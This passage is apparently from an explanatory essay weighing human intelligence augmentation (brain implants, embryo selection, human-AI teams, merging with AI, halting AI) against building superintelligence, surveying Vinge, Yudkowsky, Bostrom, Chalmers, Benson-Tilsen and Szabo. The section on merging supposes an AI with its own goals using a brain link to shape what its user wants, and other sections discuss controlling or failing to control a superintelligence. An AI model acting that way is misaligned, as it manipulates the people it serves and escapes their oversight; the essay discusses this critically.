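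The volunteers have paralysis or serious trouble speaking, and the implants give them another way to use abilities they already had, without making them more intelligent. A healthy person can get about 10 bits per second out of a computer mouse. Neuralink plans to triple the number of electrodes and is aiming for 140 words a minute, the pace of an ordinary conversation. In October 2026 Musk predicted that within a few years its users would communicate faster than the fastest speakers and typists. That would go beyond restoring a lost ability, but the company has published no date or figures to support it.

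### Would a faster connection help?

More electrodes would help healthy people only if they had more to express than their hands and mouths can convey. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister doubt that they do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they surveyed tasks that involve typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people typically get through about 10 bits per second in all of them. As Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. The figure therefore measures how quickly people can choose between possible outcomes.

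If the estimate is right, a million-bit connection would have 100,000 times the capacity a person could use. Vinge took his figure from the optic nerve, so sighted people already have a connection like that, and they still type at about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister joke that typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of electrodes might be about as fast as making a phone call.

Their count leaves out most of what the brain does. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, but the brain is also constantly controlling the fingers as they grip, turn and adjust. The measurements also can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head, because they come from people using their natural bodies. Jiang regards that as an open question.

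An implant might also detect words before a person says them, which would save time and help correct errors. But people think of many words they decide not to say. Jiang argues that a decoded word becomes communication only when the person accepts it as their own, so the system's overall speed still depends partly on how fast people can choose and confirm.

Transferring a skill into a brain looks harder than decoding speech from one. A pattern of activity copied from a pianist would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles and sense of touch, but the pianist's brain adapted to the pianist's own body over years of practice. Today's speech implants send no signals back into the brain, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of the field.

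Bits are also a poor measure of usefulness. A ten-word instruction contains only about 50 bits but can keep an AI agent working for hours. One Neuralink participant has already given commands to an agent that runs on Musk's AI model Grok. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that this was a prototype and that the company has not published its speed or accuracy. Such a link could be very valuable to someone who can't speak, but anyone else can give the agent the same instruction aloud.

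### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection is the genetic method closest to everyday use. The first company to sell it for complex traits, Genomic Prediction, started in 2019 and works through about 150 clinics, according to EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)*. The procedure has four steps:

1. A clinic collects eggs from the mother and fertilises them in a laboratory.
2. After several days, the staff take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA.
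3. Software adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a "polygenic score" for a trait.
4. The parents pick an embryo, and the clinic transfers it to the womb. If it fails to implant, they can try another.

Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* explains that researchers build the scores by finding genetic variants that correlate with a trait in large numbers of people. Herasight, which sells such scores, also recommends testing them on members of the same family. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that some early scores partly reflected ethnic background or a family's social advantages. All of a couple's embryos share these, so the parts of a score that reflect them don't help the couple choose an embryo.

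Brothers and sisters also differ less than strangers do. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out that the genetic variance within a family is half that of the population. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around the average, is therefore smaller by a factor of √2. This gives a simple formula for IQ:

expected gain = k × r × 15 ÷ √2

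The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The number k is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws lies above the average, about 0.56 for two embryos and 1.54 for ten.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the best-known early estimates of how much embryo selection could raise IQ in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed, in effect, that parents could know all the relevant genetic differences between their embryos, and that these differences account for half of the variation in IQ. On those assumptions, choosing the best of two embryos would add about 4 points, choosing the best of ten would add 11.5, and choosing the best of a hundred would add nearly 19.

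Real scores are much less accurate. Kirkegaard, an enthusiast for embryo selection, reports that Herasight's new score explains 16 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability in UK Biobank, a large British health database. The correlation is the square root of that, 0.4. The formula then gives these gains in IQ points:

| Variance that the score explains | Best of 2 embryos | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
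|---|---|---|---|
| 16 per cent (Herasight) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 33 per cent | 3.4 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 50 per cent (Shulman and Bostrom's assumption) | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

A reader commenting in the magazine Aporia used Herasight's own calculator and got a similar answer, about 7 points for ten embryos. These figures assume that the best embryo leads to a birth. If it fails to implant and the parents use the second-best of ten, the expected gain falls from 6.5 points to about 4. Many couples also have fewer than ten embryos to choose from.

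Estimated gains were smaller with earlier scores. EuroFertile cites a 2021 analysis by Patrick Turley and colleagues, whose estimate of the gain in schooling fell from 1.55 years to 0.53 once they accounted for how similar siblings are.

The gains are averages, and an individual child could turn out very differently. Critics writing in Live Science (2026) say polygenic scores are typically unreliable guides to a person's future. Herasight's figure implies that people with identical scores would still differ in IQ with a standard deviation of nearly 14 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. Parents may also find that the result isn't worth the money. *Embryo selection*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, estimated the average net value of the procedure in the United States at between a loss of $358 and a gain of $6,230, in 2016 dollars, depending on how much an IQ point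 is worth.

A small average gain could still matter for society if many parents used the method, because the share of people with very high IQs would rise sharply. Raising everyone's IQ by 6.5 points would increase the share of people above 145 from about 1.3 to 5 in a thousand.

But embryo selection would take a long time to have an effect. An embryo that parents choose at the end of 2026 will turn 18 in 2045, the year for which Kurzweil predicts the Singularity, and will probably need several more years to become a researcher. Shulman and Bostrom suggested speeding this up by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of embryos, so that several generations of selection could take place in a laboratory. At the time, researchers had made such eggs and sperm in mice but not in humans.

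A child whose parents used embryo selection thinks entirely with an ordinary human brain. However, the method does not raise the intelligence of anyone already alive.

### What happened to chess teams

Vinge proposed that tournaments admit teams of humans and computers, to find out what a person could add to a strong program. Garry Kasparov tried something similar in León, Spain, in 1998, when he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer, a format that became known as advanced chess. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw. Kasparov's superior calculation gave him much less of an advantage when both players had a machine to calculate for them.

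Online "freestyle" chess tournaments, which began in 2005, allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament using three computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were good at examining positions with the programs and deciding which advice to trust. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with machines could matter more than being a strong player or having a powerful computer.

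That skill became less valuable as the programs improved. A human partner helps by overruling the program when it is wrong, but sometimes overrules it when it is right. Suppose a program makes ten mistakes in every 100 moves, and its partner corrects five of them but spoils two good moves. The team then makes seven mistakes, fewer than the program alone. If a newer program makes only one mistake in 100 moves, and the partner still corrects half of the mistakes and spoils two good moves, the team averages 2.5 mistakes, more than the program alone.

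Chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster. People can still use them in correspondence chess, which gives players days to think about a move. A player can choose the opening and decide which lines the computer should examine in depth, but that is rarely enough to beat someone with equally good software, and most games between leading players end in draws.

### Experiments with human-AI teams

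Outside chess, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. They come from the 74 papers that met its criteria, out of 5,126 searched. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well they did together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

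| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

AI therefore usually helped people, but a person and an AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The reason is probably similar to that in chess. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision, and people who are worse at a task may also be worse at judging when the AI is wrong.

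Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. People identified 81 per cent of birds correctly and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, so working with people made the AI less accurate.

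Teams of people and AI did better at creating something, such as a text or an image (average g of +0.19), than at making decisions (−0.27). But the average for creative tasks is based on only 34 results, and the true average could be zero. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned people and AI different parts of the work in advance, which may be a better way to organise a team. The review also left out tasks that people and AI can do only together.

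The experiments predate almost all of today's AI systems. If the pattern has held, better AI will have moved more tasks from the third row of the table to the fourth, where a person's involvement makes the result worse.

Later trials with language models somewhat support this. In a trial published in 2024 by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases using the usual reference works, and half of the doctors also had GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

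In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford reported a larger trial with about 1,300 members of the public. Language models working alone named a relevant medical condition in about 95 per cent of the test cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group that didn't use the models. The people using the models often left out important details when describing the symptoms or failed to choose the right answer from the model's suggestions.

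These models are now well out of date, and a newer one might prompt users for the missing details. People could learn to use them better. But in both trials the team did not manage to use all of the AI's knowledge, so a more knowledgeable AI would not by itself have solved the problem.

### Assisting and delegating

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts people's everyday conversations with the company's Claude models into "augmentation" and "automation". In augmentation, people work through a task with Claude, ask it to check something or use it to learn. In automation, they hand over the task, for example by asking for a translation. Asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual also counts as automation.

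In November 2025, the period covered by Anthropic's January report (Anthropic, 2026), 52 per cent of Claude conversations were augmentation and 45 per cent automation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Anthropic reports that the share of augmentation in Claude's chat service had risen slightly by February 2026. Companies that connect their own software to Claude delegate much more. Anthropic classified 77 per cent of this use as automation in a 2025 report, although the share has since fallen sharply.

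How much people delegate to AI depends heavily on the product. When people write a blog post in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, a typical conversation has 13 rounds. In Claude Code, which can work independently for hours, the typical user gives one instruction. Anthropic (2026) reported these figures in June and found that Claude Code users delegated more even when the model was the same. People have also been moving their programming from chat to Claude Code, so the figures for chat alone miss some of the growth in delegation.

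These percentages cover one company's customers, and Claude classifies the conversations. They are percentages of conversations, so a task that would take a person eight hours counts the same as one that would take ten minutes. They also don't measure whether the user contributed anything useful, since a conversation counts as augmentation even if the user asks for five revisions that make Claude's good first draft worse.

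Success rates are better evidence that people improve the results. When software sent requests directly to Claude in the November 2025 data, Claude succeeded at about half of the tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. In chat, its success rate would not fall to half until the tasks reached about 19 hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Anthropic's researchers attribute the gap to users noticing and correcting Claude's mistakes. The true effect could be smaller, because people may also bring different tasks to chat and Claude judged its own success.

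Practice also seems to help. People who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The advantage fell to about 4 points after Anthropic controlled for task, model and country. Part of the remaining advantage may exist only because people who got poor results had stopped using Claude.

As AI does more of the work, people spend more of their time keeping track of it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. They built tools to monitor the agents instead, and managers looked for new staff with judgement and independence more than technical expertise. Output per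 person rose, but human attention became the bottleneck, and a brain implant that only sent instructions faster would not relieve it.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but less hiring. The most valuable uses often required companies to reorganise jobs around AI, much as Engelbart had expected people to change their methods along with their tools.

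It is harder to tell whether the people themselves become more capable. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's June report, 68 per cent said they learned more with AI. Those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. But people can feel they are learning while losing skills they no longer practise, and the survey did not test what respondents could do without AI.

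## Whether augmented humans would be a safer route

The two camps have partly swapped positions on whether augmentation would be safer. Some of the people who most fear superintelligence now want governments to hold back AI while scientists make humans smarter. Vinge, who did much to popularise augmentation as a route to the Singularity, was never sure that it would be safe.

### Vinge's doubts

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he had hoped his survey of intelligence amplification would turn up some clearly safer approaches, since people would at least take part in what was happening. Afterward, he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. An informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite".

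Vinge already worried about evolved aggression, as he did again in 2005. He wrote that people treat competition as deadly, although in the modern world the losers often copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. He thought a mind built from scratch might be much kinder than one descended from animals with fangs and talons. One of his milder proposals was software to help teams hold better meetings, but he noted that in politics it would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

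But evolution also gave people pity, loyalty and love for their children. A mind built from scratch would lack these too, unless somebody managed to build them in. Vinge claimed only that such a mind might be kinder. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, it might just as well be indifferent.

In 2010 Vinge hoped for gradual augmentation, because he thought people were too "naturally bloody-minded" for sudden augmentation to be safe. He told an AI conference that people and their early enhancements have a head start over other kinds of mind because people already exist, and that they might keep up with the first events and even influence them. He also thought later minds might want ordinary humans around as an "all-purpose backup", since disasters can happen to any being. That is a reason to preserve some people, but not to give them freedom or power.

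### Yudkowsky's bird

Yudkowsky compared the human and machine routes at length in the 2006 draft of his chapter on AI and global risk. He asked whether the human route was possible before asking whether it was desirable, to avoid growing attached to an option that did not exist. The version that Bostrom and Cirkovic published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) omits the comparison but keeps its conclusion, that augmentation is "not necessarily safer, or easier, than Friendly AI".

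He took an extreme case. Someone who is nervous about AI might prefer to scan people into computers, neuron by neuron, and then improve the scans slowly until they are far smarter than anyone alive. Yudkowsky argued that the technology this requires would let somebody build an AI first:

- Simulating a brain takes much more computing power than the brain itself has, because the simulation must reproduce every accident of biology that affects thought.
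- The likeliest way to scan a brain in enough detail is advanced nanotechnology, which could probably also produce a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains together.
- For years before the first complete scan, researchers would have extremely detailed pictures of working neural circuits.
- Nobody could improve the scanned mind without understanding how the brain produces intelligence.

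Yudkowsky compared the plan to making a jumbo jet by enlarging a living bird. He argued that anyone who knew enough about flight to do that would find it easier to build the aircraft from scratch. In the draft's conclusion, he predicted that people would end up pursuing AI, though he also suspected that humanity had to become smarter or go extinct.

He also worried about the safety of enhanced people. The parts of the brain work together within narrow limits, and a change in the balance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, can trigger schizophrenia. The further an enhanced mind moved from the normal human design, the greater the danger of madness, and a mad genius might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. Mild enhancement would be less dangerous but also less useful. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 would not produce anyone more able than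 the best living scientists, so it might be a better use of effort to recruit one of them to work on the problem.

Yudkowsky granted that a kind person starts with all the moral complexity that programmers would have to build into a Friendly AI. But he thought designers could give an AI layers of precautions and wide safety margins, which the brain never evolved. His argument about precautions is weaker now, because nobody designs today's AI systems in that kind of detail. He was right that AI would come first, since it has advanced a long way without any scanned brains.

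Because he was unsure whether enhancement or AI would be easier, he also argued against waiting for enhanced humans to solve the problem. Working on Friendly AI in the meantime would do no harm if enhancement turned out to be much easier, but waiting could be fatal if AI did. He wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented people turned up and built a Friendly AI first, but he would not rely on it.

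### Bostrom on what should come first

In a 2009 essay, Bostrom called human brain power arguably the chief limit on the development of civilisation, since every invention and theory has had to pass through a human mind. But in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he was unenthusiastic about connecting brains to computers, because brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a device outside the skull. He argued that the eyes already take in data very quickly and that the slow part is making sense of it.

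He took genetic selection more seriously, and thought biological methods could eventually produce at least a weak form of superintelligence. But machines have much more room to improve, so he expected them to overtake enhanced people. Enhancement would then matter mainly for what enhanced people did before then.

Bostrom recommended differential technological development, or slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that offer protection. Human enhancement would speed up work on AI as well as work on controlling it, but he judged that it would probably help on balance. Developers can improve an AI by trial and error, but they may get only one chance to control a superintelligence. Control therefore depends more on foresight than improving AI does, and he expected smarter people to have more foresight.

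Uploading worried him more. An uploaded person would have familiar motives, but the research might first produce an AI that used some of the brain's methods without having its values. Uploads would also still face the risk from AI later. If going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and creating uploads first adds a 10 per cent risk of its own, the uploads would have to cut the risk from AI to below about 22 per cent for their route to be safer (0.9 × 0.78 is about 0.70, the chance of surviving the direct route).

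### Chalmers's four options

The philosopher David Chalmers considered what place people would have in a world that already contained superintelligence. In *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), he argues that machines far beyond human intelligence will probably exist within centuries, unless what he calls a "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to prevent them. One of his reasons is that engineers will be able to simulate a human brain. He therefore treats brain uploading as one way to reach AI, although others had hoped it would be an alternative.

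He sees four possibilities for humans after a Singularity:

- extinction
- isolation, in which people live apart from the superintelligent minds, perhaps in a virtual world
- inferiority, in which people live alongside them as lesser beings
- integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves

Chalmers prefers integration to isolation, which means ignoring progress elsewhere, and to inferiority, which could take away much of the significance of human lives. But he doubts that a biological brain with attachments could match the speed of a fully electronic mind, so in the long run people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely. He thinks replacing the brain gradually would be the safest way to do this, because the person would be most likely to survive it.

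Integration is an end state, so it offers no protection during the years when machines are already superhuman and people are not. Current proposals for using augmentation as a defence differ mostly in how they would get people through that period.

### Merging with AI

Neuralink wants first to restore lost abilities in patients and later to extend what healthy people can do. Musk has described the long-term aim as symbiosis with AI. He has argued that even a benign superintelligence would leave people in the position of house cats, and that a fast enough connection to the brain would let them join it.

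In 2017 Altman called a merger of humans and AI probably the best outcome available, and he has since co-founded a company to work on it. The company, Merge Labs, announced itself in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors. Its stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. It hopes to reach many more neurons with less surgery by using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes.

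Both companies are trying to make communication between brains and computers much faster. They hope that someone who could exchange thoughts with an AI as easily as parts of the brain do with each other would direct it as part of themselves. Musk compares the AI to a third layer of the mind, alongside the limbic system, which produces drives and emotions, and the cortex, which does the reasoning. The cortex is the more intelligent of these two, yet it spends much of its time satisfying the limbic system's drives, and a digital layer could likewise serve both.

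The comparison with the cortex and the limbic system answers the objection that the machine part of a merged mind would make the decisions, but only if the AI is already inclined to serve. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and neither survives without the other, whereas an AI in a data centre can carry on without any particular user. If the AI has goals of its own, a connection to someone's brain also gives it a way to influence what that person wants. People would therefore need a trustworthy AI before they merged with it, so merging can't replace alignment.

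The timing is at least as difficult, because neither company has a date for a full merger and today's implants let paralysed people communicate only at about the speed of a computer mouse. A high-capacity link for healthy people would need years of trials even if the engineering went well. Until then, AI would have to stay controllable or stop improving at around the human level. Musk and Altman also run companies that are competing to build the most powerful AI, which leaves less time for their remedy to work.

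Yudkowsky has long doubted that minds merged with machines would come first. In an interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that it took a century after the first cars before anyone could begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, and that a real car would still be faster. Asked about his chances of becoming a superintelligent cyborg, he said that he did not want to be one, and that adding details to a forecast makes it less likely to come true.

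### Stopping AI first

Yudkowsky has summed up the halt that he and Soares want, with human enhancement to follow, as "back off and augment".

They would not simply ask an AI to solve the alignment problem. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website for their book, argues that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. Developers also lack a set of known right answers to train it with, and can't check whether its proposals are safe. Smarter humans might have a chance of solving the problem. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same site, describes people as "pre-aligned" because they share basic motives and values and can usually follow one another's reasoning.

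Yudkowsky doesn't believe a halt would be enough without enhancement. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, an essay that also favours enhancement, quotes his guess that ordinary alignment researchers, given a hundred years to work, would pick a "plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end. He wants people who no longer expect success from things that sometimes fail, and he would let them choose their own approach.

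Other people would struggle to tell when the enhanced researchers had reached this standard. If ordinary researchers can't recognise a bad solution from an AI, they may not recognise one from a person with an IQ of 200 either. An enhanced person probably wants to survive as much as ordinary researchers do, which makes deliberate deception less likely but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Very intelligent people are often confident in theories that turn out to be wrong, so the programme would have to improve judgement as well as reasoning.

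The halt would have to last as long as the enhancement took, probably decades, and cover every country able to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky used to think this impossible. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, he divided plans for reducing risk by whether they needed the cooperation of a small team, a majority, or everybody. Halting a technology tends to require everybody, since a single defector can ruin the plan, and he called such strategies unworkable. He told Horgan that even as king of the world he did not see how any reasonable law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers.

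But he had acknowledged in 2008 that governments might effectively control a small number of very expensive machines. The most capable AI systems now need such machines, so a halt looks more feasible than it did then. Vinge objected in 1993 that every advance in automation brings such a military or economic advantage that forbidding it merely ensures somebody else gets it first, and his objection still applies. As of the end of 2026, there is no worldwide halt.

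Supporters of a halt also need a plan for using the time. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant thought that the people now working on alignment were still the most likely to solve it, but that it would be unfortunate to get a pause without a plan.

### Raising a cleverer generation

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, works on human intelligence amplification and is especially interested in genetics. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* contrasts genetic methods, which modify a normal human brain, with brain emulation, which has to build a working mind all at once. He thinks emulation is harder, more speculative and riskier. Engineers would copy as much as they could and fill in the rest by seeing what worked, and he fears that nothing humane would guide that process.

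In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), published under his online name, Benson-Tilsen explains why he expects smarter people to make extinction less likely. He thinks they could substitute for AI as well as help control it. People mainly want AI to supply things that human ingenuity already provides, such as medicines and new sources of energy. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, developers would have less reason to gamble on a superintelligence and a weaker excuse for doing so. A richer society could also afford to monitor AI research more closely and would be better at working out treaties. A comment in the LessWrong discussion likewise contrasts a "supergenius non-social alien" with "many genius humans".

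Some of his reasons are more speculative. He suspects that bright children who are bullied or stifled at school sometimes turn to AI because they can work on it without anyone's permission, and that if they had more clever friends, they would choose projects they could do together. He says he doesn't know whether this applies to 4 per cent of such children or 40.

The obvious objection is that augmenting humans would take too long. A critic commenting on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an enhanced child born today would not be doing research for at least 20 to 25 years, whereas superintelligence is only about two years away in the median forecast based on *TasteVal*. Embryo selection also raises intelligence so little that few of the first generation would surpass the best researchers alive now, and scientists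 would need more years to develop stronger methods.

The proposal's author answers that if the danger is spread over the next 40 or 50 years, bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still reduce the risk. The critic finds this partly convincing. If each year without a solution carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, humanity has a 36 per cent chance of surviving until enhanced people find a solution in year 50, and a 45 per cent chance if they find it in year 40. But if an uncontrolled superintelligence arrives in year 15, the enhanced researchers will be too late in either case. The genetic plan therefore depends on slow progress in AI or on the kind of halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

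Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for children to grow up. A researcher in the LessWrong discussion reported slow but significant progress in making the editing more efficient, but nobody has yet used it to make an adult more intelligent. Some funding is available for such work. *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* describes the interests of one grant recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund who wants to speed up the whole field.

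### Whether smarter people would build AI sooner

Yudkowsky joked in 2008 that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If so, raising people's IQs would put more of them above that minimum. Benson-Tilsen wrote his essay because several people had asked him whether enhancement would simply supply more talent to the companies building dangerous AI.

Benson-Tilsen's shortest answer uses the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised to detect status quo bias. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it should help. He acknowledges that this isn't really a proof. An opponent can also reject the first claim, because a less intelligent humanity might take much longer to build a superintelligence, or never build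 one.

His better argument, which adds to Bostrom's point about foresight, is that doing harm usually takes less knowledge than doing good. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Extra intelligence should therefore help people make AI safe more than it helps them build dangerous AI.

Whether this is enough depends on how much faster people can think. Suppose building a superintelligence would take 20 years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for chips and training runs. Suppose also that learning to control one would take 40 years, all of it spent thinking.

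| Speed of thinking | Years until superintelligence | Years until people can control it |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 20 | 40 |
| Twice as fast | 15 | 20 |
| Three times as fast | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Four times as fast | 12.5 | 10 |

On these assumptions, a method of control comes first only if researchers think more than three times as fast. If 10 of the 40 years went to experiments that nobody could speed up, the method would never come first, however clever the researchers became. So the argument holds only if the enhancement is large and people can solve the control problem mostly by thought.

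Benson-Tilsen also hopes that smarter leaders of AI research would see the danger and stop. Someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a new disease, and he thinks a sufficiently clever developer would react the same way to AI. Developers would also find it harder to keep up their morale if many people who were plainly cleverer than them said that nobody should build superintelligence. He accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks this is harder when the danger feels concrete.

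Experience so far counts against him. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies went on building more powerful systems. A developer who fully understands the danger may still believe that a rival would continue even if the developer stopped, and greater intelligence would not make that belief less reasonable.

Benson-Tilsen answers the general complaint by saying that a society sending so many clever people into dangerous research has a serious fault, and that fixing it will also take brainpower. He doubts the sincerity of some critics because they point out the fault without trying to fix it. But new recruits could join AI companies long before anyone fixed this fault, so his reply is more convincing over a century than over the next twenty years.

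### Unequal access and changed values

Benson-Tilsen makes wide access a condition of his argument. If only a few people have a technology that makes them more powerful, people with bad intentions may capture it, or the few may begin to behave badly. If everyone has it, the majority becomes better at restraining the rest. The condition does not yet hold, because companies sell embryo screening to parents who can afford it.

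Wide access could also create pressure to accept enhancement. If employers expected their staff to have implants, refusing one would hurt a person's job prospects even where refusal was legal. Musk argues for merging with AI on the assumption that people without a connection will be left behind, and that prospect makes the choice less free than it sounds. Parents who select an embryo decide for a child who has no say, although parents already make many such decisions. A government that believed enhancement was humanity's only chance might not let individuals choose.

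Vinge thought the best that unaltered people could hope for was kind treatment, perhaps with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. He cited a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he attributed to Good, that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. An enhanced person might follow it in case someone even more enhanced came along. Vinge said most of his friends did not believe in the rule, because it is hard to say what the stronger party gains by following it.

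Enhancement might also change what people care about. A reader of the *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objected that the hard part of alignment, for humans as much as for machines, is increasing intelligence while keeping preferences the same. Others think it strange to fear clever machines but welcome people with an IQ of 300 and ordinary human drives for status.

How serious this is depends on the method, and the least disturbing methods are also the slowest. A child from a selected embryo has genes that the same parents could have passed on by chance, and learns values in the usual way, from family and other children. People have no experience with brains that contain powerful electronic parts. Vinge expected superhuman minds to communicate so fast that they could copy pieces of a self or merge them with others. If so, it may be unclear whose values such a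 mind should have kept.

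## Objections to both expectations

Both camps assume that intelligence can rise far above the human level, and that this would change history more than earlier technologies did. Other critics reject one or both assumptions, and some of them belonged to the same mailing lists as members of the two camps.

### One intelligence or many skills

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had worked on digital money among the Extropians, attacked the first assumption in a blog post of January 2011. He accepted that computers help people build better computers, but denied that anything called "general intelligence" was growing. Machines had taken over mental skills one at a time, first arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting, and each had its own period of fast improvement. Mental arithmetic was a main sign of intelligence around 1900, but a century later machines did quadrillions of sums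 for every one a person did, with little objection from anyone.

Szabo expected machines built for one job to outperform general-purpose machines at that job, just as specialists outperform generalists elsewhere in the economy. He supported this with a result about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a completely general learner. No computer can run AIXI itself, and even a time-limited version needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the environment it studies. A learner that already knows something about its environment can be enormously faster, as Ashby's machine would have been if the economy divided into separate parts.

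Szabo predicted that countless specialised programs would gradually take over nearly all intellectual work. People would live on shares in the companies that owned the machines, or earn money by entertaining and looking after one another. Horses lost their place to engines because they owned nothing, but people would own the machines. This assumes that owners keep control, so he thought the useful questions were about computer security. He expected the real threat to come from purpose-built malicious software, long before anyone had a general AI.

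General-purpose models have refuted much of this forecast. Companies now sell the same model to programmers, translators and office workers, although a narrower program could do many of these jobs. The AIXI result did not rule this out, because it concerns a learner that starts with almost no knowledge. Developers train language models on a huge record of what people already know, so the models begin with knowledge of many fields. Even the security threat came from a general model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not built solely to break into computers.

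Szabo was right that ability is uneven. The best chess players and the best predictors of protein shapes are still specialised programs, and Ashby's IQ of a million has no clear meaning. But a machine better than people at planning, programming, persuasion and science would be dangerous even if these were four separate skills. A reader of Szabo's post similarly argued that a machine able to do whatever an average person can do through a computer would transform the economy, whatever that ability was called.

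Szabo also argued that every exponential curve eventually flattens. Even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time, and exponential growth sooner or later outruns that. The writer Gwern replied that the limits are too distant to matter, citing the physicist Seth Lloyd. Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, some 115 doublings above the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil allowed for a human brain. In his interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky argued that if human ability were a natural ceiling, work on chess programs should have brought smaller and smaller returns once the programs passed the best players, and it did not. This is a good argument against a ceiling at the human level, but chess programs are specialists, so their success also fits Szabo's view.

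Chip progress may run out of funding before it reaches physical limits. Tim May, a former Intel engineer who joined the discussion, pointed out that chips had improved only because customers paid for each new generation of factories. A leading factory cost under $20 million in about 1970 and more than $5 billion by 2011. He doubted that people buying games consoles would pay for one costing $20 billion. AI companies have since supplied the demand, and will continue to do so as long as investors fund them.

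Szabo's objection is a bigger problem for the expectation of unfriendly AI, because a single dominant system would have to be superior in many fields at once. He predicted roughly that people would use many specialised tools, which is consistent with Engelbart's kind of augmentation but not with uploading. Following the writer Timothy B. Lee, Szabo argued that engineers design machines in layers so that other engineers can understand them, whereas brains evolved without any need to be understood. There may be no simple level at which anyone could copy a brain without also reproducing the underlying biology.

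### The rapture for nerds

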